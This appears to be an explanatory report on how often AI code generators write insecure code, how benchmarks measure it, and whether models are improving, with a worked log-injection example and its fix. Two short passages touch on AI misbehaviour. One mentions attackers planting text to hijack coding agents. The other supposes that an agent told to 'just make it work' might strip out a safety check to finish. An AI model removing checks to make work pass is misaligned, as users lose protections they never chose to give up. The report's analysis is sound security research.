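# Security flaws in AI-written code, and whether code generators can be required to produce safer code by default

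## What does it mean for an AI code generator to be secure by default?

An AI code generator is an AI model, or a product that runs on one, that writes code from a plain-language instruction or from the code already on the screen. Much of the code these tools write works, but some of the working code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. The person who asked for the code may never notice. Engineers have tried to make the tools avoid such flaws without being asked. Lawmakers have to decide whether to leave that effort to the tool makers, the companies that develop or sell code generators.

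### The tools and how much code they write

Code generators come in three forms. Autocomplete proposes the next few lines while a programmer types. In a chat tool, the user describes software in ordinary words, gets back a block of code and copies it into a project. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, reads and edits the project's files, runs commands and tests, and works through a task in many steps. Its user may look only at the finished change, or only at the running program.

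Vibe coding, in the narrow sense, means building software by prompting an AI tool and accepting its code without reading it closely. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) applies the term more broadly to any generation of code from plain-language instructions, and holds the user responsible for validating the result. According to the Centre, vibe coding lets people with limited programming experience build projects, but secure code still takes technical expertise. Someone who cannot read code can hardly validate it, so the safety of that person's software depends largely on what the tool does by default.

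Nobody has measured what share of all new code AI writes. The best recent figure is for GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, where programmers propose changes to a project as "pull requests" that someone then accepts or rejects. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests there, or 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counts pull requests, not lines of code, as Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. It also counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher. These drafts go through the same review as any other change, but they give reviewers more to check because about 87% of them touch several files, compared with 79% of other pull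 requests.

Individual companies give higher numbers. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, all of it approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. Nolan (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put his company's share at "pretty much 100%" in January. Surveys give lower figures. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, asked people who write code or manage developers, and the 979 who answered estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) lists several such figures and warns against averaging them, because they cover different people and define AI's contribution differently. The upward trend is clearer than the current share, and Sonar's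 respondents expected their own figure to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

### One flaw, worked through

Most programs keep a log, a file to which they add a line for each event. People read it when something has gone wrong. Suppose a user asks a code generator for a function that writes each visitor's message into the log, along with the time. A typical answer in the language Python would be:

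```python
from datetime import datetime

def log_message(msg):
    timestamp = datetime.now().strftime("%Y-%m-%d %H:%M")
    with open("app.log", "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

The function does its job. A visitor sends "Hello", and the log gains a line with the time and the word "Hello". But a visitor can also send a message that contains a line break, followed by text in the same format as a real entry. The log then looks like this:

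```
[2026-12-05 09:14] Received: Hello
[2026-12-05 09:15] Payment confirmed for order 1182
```

Nobody paid for order 1182. The visitor typed the second line, and neither a person nor a program reading the file can tell it from a genuine entry. One more line of code prevents this, by turning the two characters that can end a line into spaces:

```python
def log_message(msg):
    timestamp = datetime.now().strftime("%Y-%m-%d %H:%M")
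    msg = msg.replace("\r", " ").replace("\n", " ")
    with open("app.log", "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

Now the invented payment appears on the same line as "Hello", so it is clearly part of the visitor's message. The request included nothing about line breaks or attackers, and both functions satisfy it. They write identical logs for ordinary messages, so a user who tries out the program will see no difference.

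Programmers call this flaw log injection or log forging. It can be serious because investigators rely on logs after a break-in. MITRE's *CWE-117* describes attackers using forged entries to cover their tracks or implicate someone else. *CWE-117* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, gives an example in which an attacker enters a specially crafted username on a login page to add a false record of a failed login by "administrator".

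The first function above also resembles code that models write. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models and found Python samples that put the message into the log unchanged, in a line almost identical to the one in that function. Models are unusually bad at avoiding this flaw, and did so only 12% of the time in the tests behind Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

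The "117" identifies an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types that the non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE describes its entries as weaknesses that "can become vulnerabilities". If only the logging function's author can send messages to it, the weakness exists but no attacker can reach it. It becomes a vulnerability once the program is open to the public and somebody trusts the log.

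A CVE, by contrast, is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in one product. CVE-2021-20333, for instance, describes a flaw in MongoDB Server, a widely used database, where specially crafted commands could create artificial log entries. The record lists the affected versions, such as 4.2 releases before 4.2.10. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public database, links 241 vulnerability records to CWE-117. That count is a poor measure of how common the weakness is, since software that a company writes and runs only for itself seldom gets a CVE.

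### What the phrase covers

A code generator is secure by default to the extent that the code it writes is safe when the user doesn't mention security or change any settings. In the example, a tool that is secure by default in this respect gives the second function to someone who asked only for a log. The phrase is older than these tools, and government agencies have long urged makers of ordinary software to make their products secure by default. For those products the phrase usually refers to the product's own settings, such as a router shipping without a shared factory password, while for a code generator it refers to the software the tool produces.

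To be secure by default, a code generator must produce secure code without being told to. Adding "make this secure" to a prompt tests how well the tool follows a security instruction, and so does putting security rules in an agent configuration file, a file in the project that directs the coding agent. Santos de Moura and colleagues made this distinction in their experiment with the CWEval benchmark, which has two sets of prompts, one of which tells the model to write secure code. They used only the other set, reasoning that it reflects ordinary use.

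In practice, the distinction between secure by default and secure on request is less clear, because code generators also respond to the surrounding code. If every other function in a project cleans its input, a tool may well do the same without being asked. Autocomplete relies mostly on the surrounding code. The default therefore probably matters most in new projects, which have no careful code to imitate and are where vibe coders tend to start.

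Security by default is also a matter of degree. A tool can handle one type of weakness reliably and miss another, or do well in Python and badly in C. "Secure by default" is therefore a weak claim unless it specifies the weaknesses, the languages and the success rate.

A secure default protects users with honest requests, such as the person who asked for a logging function, by giving them safe code. People easily confuse this with refusing to write malware, which denies code to users with bad intentions. A tool could refuse every request for a computer virus and still give honest users logging code that lets strangers forge entries.

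Protecting the tool itself is also a separate matter. A coding agent reads files and web pages and runs commands on its user's machine, so an attacker may plant text in one of those files to hijack it. Tool makers need defences against that, and Rojas notes that the speed of agents has created more openings for attack around developers' tools. The two problems can overlap, since a hijacked agent might write harmful code. But the forgeable log came from a normal request to a tool that was working as usual, with no attacker involved when the code was written.

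Code produced under a secure default can still have flaws, even for a problem as small as log injection. The safe version above stops forged lines, but a message can still carry a script that runs when an administrator opens the log in a poorly built web page, a danger OpenSSF also mentions. OpenSSF's own corrected example is much stricter and accepts only usernames of up to 64 characters, made of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. That restriction would be useless for free-text messages, and the example still comes with a note that production code needs further protection where it writes to the log.

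Protections in professional software can also be incomplete. The logging library morgan, which records requests to web servers, added protection against log injection in versions 1.11.0 and 1.12.0. It neutralised control characters, backslashes and the rarer Unicode characters that some programs treat as line breaks. According to an advisory of September 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, it missed the double quote, which morgan uses to separate the fields of an entry, so attackers could still inject text. The protection was still useful because it blocked the easiest method of attack. MITRE warns that a filter for known bad input is "likely to miss at least one undesirable input".

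Researchers use "secure" in a limited sense. Santos de Moura and colleagues count code as secure if it passes a set of tests for particular weaknesses. Code that passes could still have weaknesses that nobody tested for.

### Where a default can sit, and who may change it

Any measure in a code generator or its surroundings that prevents, detects or contains insecure code is a guardrail. A guardrail contributes to the default if it operates without the user switching it on, and there are several places to put one:

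- **Training:** the tool maker can reward a model during training for code that passes security tests, so that it learns to produce the second logging function on an ordinary request.
- **Hidden instructions:** the tool maker can attach text to every request, out of the user's sight, that tells the model to treat outside input as hostile.
- **Checks on output:** the product can scan the new function for known insecure patterns and have the model repair it before the user receives it, provided the scanner covers the flaw (OpenSSF lists a log-injection check for the scanner CodeQL and none for Bandit).
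- **Libraries:** the authors of a logging library can make it escape line breaks on every call, which protects the program even if the model never considers them.
- **Hosting:** the platform that runs the finished program can store each log entry as a separate structured record, so that a line break inside a message no longer starts a new entry.

The tool maker controls only some of these places. Other companies or volunteers often write the libraries and run the hosting platforms, which makes it harder to hold one party responsible for the result.

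A default also differs from a ban because users can ask for the other behaviour and get it. A programmer hunting for an error may have good reason to want multi-line messages in the log exactly as they arrived, and a teacher may need the insecure version to show students how the attack works. OpenSSF does this on its own page, which a tool under a strict ban could not help write. The risk also depends on the project. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security treats a prototype without sensitive data as a much smaller risk than a login system that handles personal information, and advises more review and testing as the risk rises.

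A forced choice lies between the two, and there is some evidence that it works on models. Many web applications recognise a logged-in user by a signed token, a piece of data whose signature the program has to check. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared how often working code for this task failed the security test in different languages. The share was 73% in Go and 71% in C, and the insecure samples they inspected checked the signature but accepted any algorithm of a certain family. The share was 4% in Python. The Python library lets the programmer choose the algorithm but raises an error if none is named, so almost every sample named one.

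It can be hard to decide what counts as an override. A user who writes "Keep the line breaks, I need them for debugging" is clearly overriding the default. "Just make it work" is not an override, but a coding agent given that instruction might remove a safety check that causes an error in order to finish the task. If the user didn't know, nobody would have chosen the less secure version.

Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on how far tool makers can move the default towards safe code, and what they lose in working software, time and money by doing so. Whether the law can require them to do it is a separate question, but the answer depends partly on what is technically possible, since a rule could hardly demand a default that no tool maker can deliver or that no outsider can test.

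## How do researchers measure whether generated code is secure?

Researchers usually measure security with a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks that they give to every model in the same way, with a fixed method for deciding which answers are safe. Published rates of insecure code range from about 11% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks, the tests and how the rate is calculated, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers measured it.

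### A benchmark, step by step

CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, tests both whether each answer works and whether it is safe. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built it with 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The tasks cover 31 types of weakness, and each asks for a single function.

Researchers first choose tasks where a model is likely to write code with a known weakness. Ordinary programming exercises are seldom suitable, since a function that sorts a list, for example, gives an attacker little to exploit. Peng and colleagues started from descriptions of known weaknesses and wrote at least two working reference answers for each task, including an unsafe one to show that working code can contain the weakness and a safe one to show that the task can be done without it.

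Next, the researchers give the model part of a source file, with the function's name, its inputs and outputs, and a comment describing what the function should do. Nothing in the file mentions security, and Peng and colleagues even kept words like "safe" and "unsafe" out of the variable names. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so one attempt reveals little. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 samples for each task, or 11,900 per model.

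Each sample then goes through functional tests and security tests. For the logging function, a functional test might check that "Hello" reaches the log. A security test might send the message with the invented payment and check that the log gains only one line. CWEval's security tests also check for effects of an attack that don't show up in a function's output. Some measure running time, because an attacker may be able to keep a function busy indefinitely with one well-chosen input. Others check whether the program accessed memory outside its bounds or altered data it should have left alone.

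A sample can pass either set of tests and fail the other, so both matter. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) give an example in which a model wrote a function that worked but was insecure. When they applied a technique meant to make the model's output safer, the new answer contained only the imports and the function's declaration. That answer passes every security test because the function has no code inside.

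### From test results to a rate

The simplest measure is the security pass rate, the share of generated samples in which a test finds no targeted flaw. Veracode's 12% for log injection is an example. Empty functions raise this rate because they contain no flaws to find, so CWEval's main measures count only code that works.

Suppose a model produces *n* samples for a task. Of these, *p* work, and *b* both work and pass the security tests. Then:

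```
func@k     = average over all tasks of  1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k = average over all tasks of  1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* samples out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* picks fail, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one succeeds. When *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to *p/n* and *b/n*, the shares of samples that succeed.

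The score depends heavily on *k*, the number of samples drawn per task. If only 2 of 100 samples for a task are working and safe, the task scores 0.02 at *k* = 1 but 0.75 at *k* = 50. The higher score shows that the model can produce a safe answer if someone keeps asking and can recognise one. *k* = 1 is the better measure of a tool's default behaviour because it matches a user who asks once and accepts the result.

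Santos de Moura and colleagues add two measures that they take from Cannavale and colleagues. In the second, *p* and *b* are totals over a group of tasks:

```
functionality-security gap     = func@k − func-sec@k
conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p
```

For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 is 0.94 and the gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 is 0.28, so func-sec@1 is about 0.66. Out of every 100 samples, about 94 work, of which about 66 are secure and 28 are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate counts only the samples that work, so it is 28 divided by 94, or about 30%.

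The gap between the share of samples that work and the share that both work and are safe can mislead on its own, because it also narrows when a model gets worse at writing working code. Peng and colleagues tested a small model, CodeLlama 7B, before and after a form of security training. Its gap fell from 17 percentage points to 8, but the share of samples that worked also fell, from 31% to 15%, and the share that worked and were safe fell from 14% to 7%. The conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working samples that were vulnerable, barely changed, from 55% to 52%.

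### Ways of finding a flaw

CWEval runs the code, but many benchmarks instead rely on static analysis, which examines code for insecure patterns without running it. This is practical for very large numbers of samples and needs no hand-written attacks. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, converts a program into a database and searches it for problems such as a route by which a visitor's input can reach a sensitive command unchecked. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used CodeQL in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early test of GitHub's assistant Copilot. They counted a sample as vulnerable if it contained a known weakness, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

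A static analysis rule detects only the patterns its author thought of. Peng and colleagues show this with a function meant to check whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. CodeQL caught two unsafe versions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a version that was safe.

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, checked the same generated code by machine and by hand, which showed how much an analyser can miss. They gave Copilot 130 Python prompts covering 75 types of weakness and checked each answer only for the weakness its prompt was designed to elicit. CodeQL found that weakness in 24 answers (18.46%), and another analyser, Bandit, found it in 14. Siddiq and Santos found it by hand in 96 answers (73.84%). Even if all of CodeQL's alerts were correct, it missed three quarters of the flaws.

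The detector in Meta's CyberSecEval has a better record. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wrote rules for 50 types of weakness in eight languages, then labelled 50 model-generated answers per language by hand to test them. Of the answers the detector flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79% of all the insecure answers (its recall). The detector flagged about 30% of the code produced by the seven models in the study, which implies a true rate of roughly 36% after correcting for both kinds of error (0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79).

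However, Bhatt and colleagues also used the detector to choose the tasks, by searching open-source code for lines it flagged and turning those into prompts. Flaws the detector can't recognise were therefore unlikely to enter the benchmark, and its recall on other code is probably below 79%. When Peng and colleagues reran the detector, which worked poorly on incomplete snippets, it flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples.

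Some evidence does support CodeQL. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), its results matched manual inspection for 37 of 40 outputs, though it had an advantage because 12 of its 41 rules came from earlier benchmarks and fitted particular tasks. The sample contained 20 flagged and 20 unflagged outputs, and the reported figures imply that 2 of the unflagged ones were insecure. If CodeQL flagged only 10% of outputs, and 10% of the unflagged ones were still insecure, it would miss about half of all the insecure code.

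How well an analyser does depends heavily on the tasks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the analysers Bandit and Semgrep on code from several benchmarks. The two flagged 80–94% of the insecure working programs on RiskyPy, but only 4–6% on SecEvalPlus. RiskyPy's makers had kept only tasks where an analyser flagged a model's solution. The analysers also flagged most of the safe programs on RiskyPy, which makes their high detection rate there less impressive.

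These comparisons mostly treat human review as the correct answer, but human reviewers disagree. Lunghi and colleagues had two experts, with seven and eight years of experience, label the same 50 programs as secure or not secure. The experts agreed on 33. One labeled 30 programs secure and the other only 17, mainly because the second was stricter. However, they had to answer a broad question, whether the program contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. Siddiq and Santos looked for one named weakness per sample, which is easier to judge, so their hand count is probably more reliable than this disagreement suggests. Human review is also far too slow for the 380,800 programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested.

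Dynamic tests, such as those in CWEval, run the code on attack inputs. A failure means the attack worked, so reviewers don't have to argue about how strict to be. A pass shows only that the code withstood the attacks tested. Writing these attacks takes skilled labour, which keeps such benchmarks small. Several of CWEval's 31 weaknesses rest on one or two tasks, so a score for a single weakness may reflect a quirk of the task. CWEval is also public and older than most of the models researchers now test with it. Its tasks may have entered the models' training data, which would make newer models look safer than they are.

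Formal verification attempts to cover every possible input. The tool ESBMC translates a program into a logical formula that is true only if some input causes an error within a given number of steps, then searches for such an input. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an error in a C program that GPT-4 wrote to add two numbers. If a user enters 2,147,483,647 and 1, the sum exceeds the largest whole number the program can store, and the program outputs −2,147,483,648. This is certainly an error, but whether it is a vulnerability depends on what the program does with the sum. It hardly matters in a program that only adds two numbers for its user.

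Tihanyi and colleagues collected 331,000 C programs from nine models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 310,531. ESBMC found errors in 62.07% of these and verified 8% as free of the errors it looks for. It ran out of time on 27% and could not process the other 3%, so the researchers describe their result as "at least 62.07%". Even the verified programs may be unsafe, because ESBMC generally can't detect SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query, or cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. Those attacks depend on how a database or browser interprets text, which is very hard to express in a formula.

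Different methods flag different programs because each misses different flaws. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) applied two methods to 4,962 C++ solutions to programming-contest problems. When the programs were run with tools that report memory and arithmetic errors, 657 triggered an alert. ESBMC flagged 1,280. Only 120 programs were in both groups, and the two methods gave opposite results on whether AI or human code was worse. Incomplete coverage may be part of the reason. The test runs used the contests' example inputs and no attacks, while ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the full collection of 8,918 programs.

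### Why published rates differ so widely

The 62% that Tihanyi and colleagues found is far above the figure from Tóth and colleagues. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, that team found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11.16% of 2,500 PHP websites that GPT-4 had generated. At the other extreme, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python prompts to seven tools and found 995 flaws in the 567 resulting snippets. Depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of snippets had at least one. The studies differ in more than their results:

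| Study | Code | What counted as insecure | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiq and Santos | Copilot, Python | The one weakness each prompt was meant to tempt | 18% by CodeQL, 74% by hand |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Seven models, eight languages | A match with a rule for insecure practices | 30% |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | Nine models, C | Any memory or arithmetic error that ESBMC can find | At least 62% |
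| Tóth and colleagues | GPT-4, PHP websites | An exploitable vulnerability | At least 11% |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, five languages | Working code that fails an attack test | 28% of all samples, 30% of working ones |
| Morkonda and colleagues | Seven tools, Python | Any of 12 serious weaknesses | 73–90% |

Most of these researchers chose tasks that provoke flaws. Morkonda and colleagues reused prompts that earlier researchers wrote to elicit particular weaknesses, whereas Tihanyi and colleagues asked for small programs of all kinds, such as calculators and QR code readers. The same model can produce insecure code at quite different rates on different benchmarks. When Lunghi and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 41% of its working programs were insecure on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, and 62% were insecure on SecEvalPlus. The tasks may not explain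 the whole difference, because the benchmarks also measure security differently. BaxBench attacks a running server, while SecEvalPlus runs security tests on each program.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. CWEval and SecurityEval check for one weakness per task, but Morkonda and colleagues searched every snippet for all 12 weaknesses, which gives each snippet more chances to fail. About a quarter of the 995 flaws they found came from one setting, the debug mode of the web framework Flask, which can let an outsider run code on the server. Debug mode is dangerous on a live website but useful on a programmer's own machine, and you can't tell from a snippet alone where it will run. They also didn't test whether the code works.

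In that study, CodeQL found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses, including three for which it had no rule, so Morkonda and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for them instead. GPT-4o identified 436 of the 995 flaws, including some in code it had written itself.

One experiment can yield several rates, depending on the denominator. On BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a working application in 65.9% of its attempts and one that both worked and withstood the attacks in 38.9%, a functionality-security gap of 27 points. The attacks succeeded against 32% of all its applications, including some that didn't fully work, and against 41% of the working ones. It failed to deliver an application that was both working and safe in 61% of attempts. A headline could accurately use any of these figures. They are closer together for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose code nearly always works.

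The programming language affects which flaws are possible. C programmers manage memory by hand, and about two thirds of the errors that Tihanyi and colleagues found came from either using an address that points to nothing or reading typed input into too small a space, which are both memory mistakes. PHP manages memory automatically, but PHP websites are exposed to SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which ESBMC would not have caught. We therefore can't conclude from the figures of 62% for C and 11% for PHP that a model's C code is six times as dangerous as its PHP.

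Recent papers may also test old models. Morkonda and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, but the tools they tested include Claude 3 and GPT-4o, which was two years old by then. On CWEval, the gap for OpenAI's flagship models fell from 0.30 with GPT-4o to 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026. The 73–90% range is therefore a poor guide to what the same companies offer now.

### What a benchmark rate does not mean

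None of these figures measures the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. To estimate that share, researchers would also need to know how often real requests involve each kind of risk, which a benchmark made up of risky tasks can't show. Suppose that 30% of working answers to risky requests are insecure. If one request in ten is risky, about 3% of all working answers will have such a flaw. If half are risky, the figure is 15%.

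The share of whole programs with a flaw could be much higher, because a program contains many functions. A program with ten risky functions, each with an independent 30% chance of being insecure, has a 97% chance of containing at least one insecure function.

CWEval also tests functions in isolation. In a real project, the surrounding code may clean the input before it reaches the function, or a reviewer may catch the flaw. Benchmarks are better suited to comparing models on the same tasks and tests, or checking whether a new version does worse than the last. A regulator who set a maximum rate of insecure code would also have to specify the tasks, the tests and the denominator.

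## How often do current models write insecure code, and is it getting better?

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub's Copilot. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) credit this result with prompting much of the later testing. ChatGPT did worse in another early test. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that only 5 of its 21 programs were secure without further prompting.

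The rate for current models still depends on the test. On one benchmark, OpenAI's July 2026 flagship model wrote working but insecure code in 13% of its attempts. The models tied for first on another benchmark failed 27% of its tasks in October. On a third set of tasks, about two thirds or more of the working code from four leading models contained the flaw the task was meant to expose.

It is easier to measure whether models are improving than how often they write insecure code, because a tester can give different models the same tasks. Veracode has done this since July 2025, and for a year it reported that security had stalled. Santos de Moura and colleagues did the same with seven model families, and every family improved.

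### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for flaws and help repair them, tests models on 80 tasks (*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026). The test has five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses (SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and insecure encryption algorithms). Each task is an unfinished function with a comment describing what it should do, and the model can complete it in a safe or an unsafe way. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the answer.

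Veracode has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its reports recommend its products. This is a bigger problem for the scores themselves than for the trend. If the scanner is too strict, it lowers scores in every round, so a change between rounds should still reflect a change in the models, provided Veracode hasn't altered the scanner.

The average share of cases in which Veracode found no security flaws barely changed over a year. It was 55% in the company's first report (Veracode, 2025), 55% again in spring 2026, and 56% in July, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The models had clearly improved in other respects, since the share of answers with valid syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to nearly 100%. Of the 11 new models tested in the July round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, six scored between 50% and 53%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max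 scored lowest at 50%.

On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced its "first meaningful gain", to an average score of 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the round covered 18 models, the weakest of which scored between 44% and 50%. He points out that an average over 18 models isn't directly comparable with an average over 11 others. The average could rise without any developer improving, for instance if the new list had a smaller share of weak models.

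Veracode also presented the 73% as a record that broke "the previous high of 68%". But a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) cited that score as evidence that even the best models had got worse. There are 80 tasks, so each is worth 1.25 percentage points. The rise from 72% to 73% is about one task and the reported decline from 72% to 68% about three, which are both too small to tell us much.

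OpenAI did, however, lose its lead during that year. In October 2025, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 (70%) were far ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (59%), xAI's Grok 4 (55%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (49%). Anthropic had made no visible progress for some time. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) lists six Claude models from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, all between 49% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.1, a difference of about 19 tasks, which is much too large to be noise.

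The scores of OpenAI's models have been nearly flat since GPT-5. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, and Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports a score two points higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6-Sol added another three. Although GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose only slightly, its Python score rose by 15 points. If the four languages count equally, the Python gain alone should have raised the overall score by almost four points, so scores in the other three languages must have fallen by about two points on average.

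GPT-5's advantage seems to have come from reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning, scored 52%. The difference is smaller across all developers, with reasoning models averaging 56% and other models 51% in the July 2026 report. Veracode wrote in the spring that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were no better than the older GPT-4.1, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's score unless Veracode ran them with little reasoning.

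Other differences between models mattered less in July. Models specialised for coding averaged 51%, against 52% for general-purpose ones, and large models averaged 53%, against 51% for small ones. By October the gap between large and small models had grown slightly, to 55% against 51%.

### What the averages hide

The results by type of weakness look even more static than the overall average:

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
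|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption algorithms | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk noticed that these numbers don't match the headline figure. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, but the scores for the four weaknesses in the October column average 50.4%, and those for the four languages average 52.9%. The test has five tasks for every pairing of language and weakness, so all three averages should be about the same. The July report has a similar problem, because averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models can't produce an overall figure of 56%.

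Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post. One possibility is that Veracode's breakdowns include older models from earlier rounds, while the headline figure covers only the latest. If so, the table understates what the newest models can do.

The leading models, at least, must do far better on cross-site scripting and log injection than the table suggests. GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of 80 tasks, or about 58. Half of the tasks concern SQL injection and encryption. Even if the model passed all 40 of those, it must also have passed about 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 44%. In the same round, the averages for those two weaknesses were below 14% and about 12%. The same arithmetic gives at least 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, assuming that Veracode kept the same test design. So the leading models avoid at least one of the two weaknesses much of the time, even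 though Veracode presents both as a limit of current AI.

Scores also differ greatly by language. In July, 63% of the Python answers passed but only 30% of the Java answers. Veracode calls Java the one language with a clear and consistent upward trend, but its pass rate rose only from 29% in the spring to 31% in October. At that pace, Java would take many years to catch up.

### Three generations in seven families

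Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum used CWEval, which attacks the running code instead of scanning it, to compare three successive flagship models from each of seven developers, along with smaller versions where the developer offered them. OpenAI and Google keep their models proprietary. The other five, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models.

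In every family, the newest flagship model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first one did. Among the newest flagships, the functionality-security gap, which is the share of samples that work but fail the security test, still ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how the gap changed, in percentage points, when each model had one attempt per task. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

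| Developer | Flagship models, oldest first | Second model against first | Third model against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1* | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0* | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, Qwen 3 Coder, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 4.7, GLM 5.2 | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5* | −3.7 |
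| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7* |

The rows cover different lengths of time. OpenAI's three models span 26 months and MiniMax's span less than six, so MiniMax improved less overall but at a faster rate.

OpenAI made all of its progress with GPT-5, after which the gap widened slightly, from about 0.10 to 0.13. Veracode's results show the same jump and plateau. This agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real, because one test scans the code and the other attacks it, so they share few weaknesses. The jump also coincided with the change from GPT-4o, which answered directly, to GPT-5, which used reasoning. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek made the second-largest improvement with models that the team ran without it, and all three of MiniMax's models use reasoning.

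Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working code in 69% of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 94%. The share of code that was both working and secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two shares hardly changed. The gap narrowed by 10.7 points when the researchers allowed 50 attempts per task and checked whether any of them was both working and secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently write a safe version of many functions for which its first answer is often unsafe.

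Given 50 attempts, the second models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot did worse than the first. For some tasks, they had apparently lost the ability to produce any safe answer. Performance recovered with the third models, but anyone who had upgraded to the second in the meantime would have lost some security, and the usual coding scores would not have shown it.

Users who choose a smaller, cheaper model usually give up little or no security. The researchers made 22 comparisons between a flagship and its compact sibling and found no significant difference in 13. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap is 4.8 points narrower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because Flash is six months newer. The compact models' disadvantage has shrunk over time for Google and Alibaba, but GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6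 Sol's when each gets one attempt. Luna is also less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the weaknesses the team examined closely.

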